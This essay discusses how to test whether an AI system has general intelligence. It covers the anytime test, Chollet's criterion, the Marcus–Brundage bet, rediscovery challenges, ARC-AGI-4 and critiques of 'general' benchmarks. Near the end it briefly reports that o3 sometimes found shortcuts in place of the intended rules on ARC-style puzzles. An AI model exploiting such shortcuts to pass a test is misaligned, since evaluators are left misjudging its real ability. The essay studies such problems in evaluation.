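A low score in a few puzzle families can also be due to chance. Suppose there are 100 families of 20 puzzles each, and a system's real success rate is 80% in all of them. By luck alone, it would get 12 or fewer puzzles right in about three families. Someone who looked only at the lowest scores would wrongly conclude that the system had three weaknesses. To check for this, the people who wrote the lowest-scoring families can write new puzzles to test the system on. It will score low again if the weakness is real, but usually not if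 the first score was bad luck.

### The anytime test

Existing proposals meet some of these conditions and fail others. The most mathematical is the anytime test from *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), intended for any person, animal or machine, however fast or clever. It builds on Legg and Hutter's idea of averaging performance over many environments. A computer generates the environments and adjusts their difficulty to suit the test taker. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs.

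The test also excludes environments where the player can get stuck in a state in which its actions no longer matter, such as the "hell" that Leike and Hutter later used to argue against universal intelligence. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say the test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments, so the problem of choosing a reference machine remains.

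*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested a simplified version. Each player moved around a network of three to nine cells, along with two characters, Good and Evil, that each repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Good left rewards and Evil left penalties, and players had to work out which was which. Both appeared on screen as neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have given people information that the computer didn't have.

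Twenty people from a university department played against Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. A player moving at random would average zero. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had helped Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments and keeping the best. Even so, they didn't consider the program very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough. I think they were right, but their reasoning shows how hard it is to avoid relying on human judgement. Their test was based on mathematical principles and gave both sides the same tasks, yet they rejected its result because it was absurd.

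### Finding tasks that people can do and AI can't

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so it doesn't depend on a fixed test. Kamradt's version covers any problem that people can solve and AI can't, which might include problems that only one expert in a thousand can solve.

Either version deals well with systems prepared for known puzzles, because people can keep writing new ones. A single agreed counterexample is enough to show that a system fails. Showing that it passes is much harder, because people may have found no counterexamples only because they haven't looked very hard. One odd exception that matters to no one, such as a particular optical illusion, could also keep a system from being called AGI for years.

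A fixed search would make the criterion more practical. Testers could pay 100 setters for a month, offer a prize for every puzzle family that most people solve and the AI doesn't, and publish the number they find. This would complement the lottery, because a random sample estimates how often a system fails, but people looking for failures are better at finding rare ones. The search results shouldn't be treated as a failure rate, though, because the setters choose puzzles that the AI gets wrong.

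### Ten tasks with a deadline

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage has the clearest advance claim of these proposals. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing obituaries without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing at least 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

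The bet's terms allow a good deal of preparation. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may do some tailoring, using up to around a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. A panel of judges has broad discretion over everything else. Developers have also had the list of tasks since 2024, so the bet doesn't test whether AI can handle tasks its makers didn't expect.

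Only one of the ten tasks in Brundage's bet involves puzzles. It requires a system to learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in the world of that game. Brundage could still win if a system failed this task. He could also lose even if a system were as broad as a very capable professional, because three of the tasks are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Failing those three would leave only seven tasks, which is too few for him to win.

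Even if the ten tasks were a random sample of human work, success at eight would be compatible with a failure rate of about 51%. One of the bet's tasks, translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, has a stricter standard, which is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. By the earlier formula, that would still allow a failure rate of up to 14% on similar papers.

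### Rediscovering or inventing a theory

Other proposals replace many small puzzles with one large problem. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Like writing puzzles after the system is finished, the cut-off date keeps the answer out of the training data, as long as no later material is included by mistake.

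Success would be astonishing, and nobody could put it down to luck. But it would be weak evidence of breadth, because with only one family in the sample, the formula allows a failure rate of up to 95%. The question would also reveal part of the solution by pointing the system towards two known facts. By 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein had already connected gravity with acceleration. The test also needs a model trained from scratch on old documents, so it couldn't directly assess the models that companies sell.

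The game Starburst avoids that last problem by having players work out the physical laws of a fictional universe from observations of its sky. Its designers say that players need almost no knowledge of real physics or mathematics, and they have kept the game largely private to prevent leaks. It is a good test of discovery, but it takes a person between 5 and 50 hours, so there are few human results for comparison. It is also only one family of puzzles.

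ARC Prize is moving in the same direction. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cites the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If so, the earlier stage of deciding what the problem is remains to be tested.

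A test that asks a system to invent something will be difficult to score. If the testers already have the invention they are looking for, the task is a rediscovery, and they may reject a better idea that they hadn't thought of. If they don't have it, they need another way to judge what the system produces. The Lovelace Test, an older proposal on the AGI Society's list, looks for creations that a system's designers can't explain through its design. This may have been a demanding standard when programmers wrote every rule by hand. But developers of large neural networks can't fully explain how their models produce even an ordinary paragraph, so today's models would pass too easily.

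An invention made for a fictional world might be easier to judge. Testers could ask for a device or method that achieves something in a simulation, then run the simulation to see whether it works. It isn't yet public whether ARC-AGI-4 will do anything like this. Its human baseline will be interesting either way, since most people rarely invent anything on demand.

### Can any finite test represent a general ability?

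Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no collection of test data can demonstrate general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

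Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. People treated both as measures of general ability in seeing or in understanding language. GLUE's makers chose its tasks by gathering 30 suggestions from colleagues and dropping some for reasons such as licensing, not by working from a theory of what understanding language requires. In one count, 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and 1% from China. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called the result a milestone "toward general AI".

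Raji and colleagues don't think bigger benchmarks would help, because even a larger benchmark can't cover everything in the world. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks. To study broader abilities, they suggest methods such as analysing a system's errors, testing it with examples designed to make it fail, and removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

People often draw sound conclusions about large populations from small samples. An opinion poll can do this if it chooses people at random from a defined population. GLUE had no defined population of tasks and no random selection, since some researchers chose the tasks they found interesting and convenient. A lottery among puzzle setters would meet both conditions. Using the test only once would also remove the incentive to spend years raising a score on it.

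This reply works for puzzles, but it narrows the conclusion considerably. A sample of puzzle families can't represent abilities that puzzles don't require, just as a poll of British voters can't predict an election in Brazil. The conclusion would also have to mention the setters, the instructions and the date, the kind of context that Raji and colleagues accuse "general" benchmarks of hiding. They would probably accept the result in that form but object to the headline.

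A system that passes by solving 97 out of 100 puzzle families may be using the rules that the setters intended, or it may have found shortcuts, as o3 sometimes did on the simpler ARC-style puzzles. Reading a sample of its solutions would help to tell which.

### What a pass would leave open

A system that passed a test like this would have shown that it can work out methods for new kinds of puzzle about as well as people can, over a much wider range than any current benchmark covers. Its success couldn't be due to leaked answers, a single clever trick, or engineers adapting the software to each family of puzzles. The system could still be called narrow only if that meant it was limited to puzzles.

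Passing the test would reveal little about the system's goals, because the setter supplies the goal of every puzzle. We still wouldn't know whether the system could choose a worthwhile problem for itself, or whether it would pursue its own aims over months if given the chance, as the argument from instrumental convergence assumes.

Reliability must also be judged separately, because the right standard depends on the job. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but anyone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. Long jobs are harder to complete reliably. If a system gets each step of a 50-step job right 99% of the time, and nothing alerts it to its mistakes, it will complete the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time. Puzzles hide this weakness when wrong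 steps lead to obvious dead ends, which alert the system to its mistakes.

Open-ended work would also remain untested, since every puzzle has a checkable answer. Epoch AI's staff rejected research reports from models that had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, and success in a hundred more puzzle families wouldn't guarantee a better report. Testing open-ended work takes experts willing to read it, and they will sometimes disagree about its quality.

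Physical skill would need a different test. Marcus and Brundage left it out of their bet, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. That was sensible for a bet about software, but it excludes much of what people do, including most work in a kitchen or on a building site. If a robot failed in an unfamiliar kitchen, the testers would have to work out whether its reasoning or its hands were at fault.
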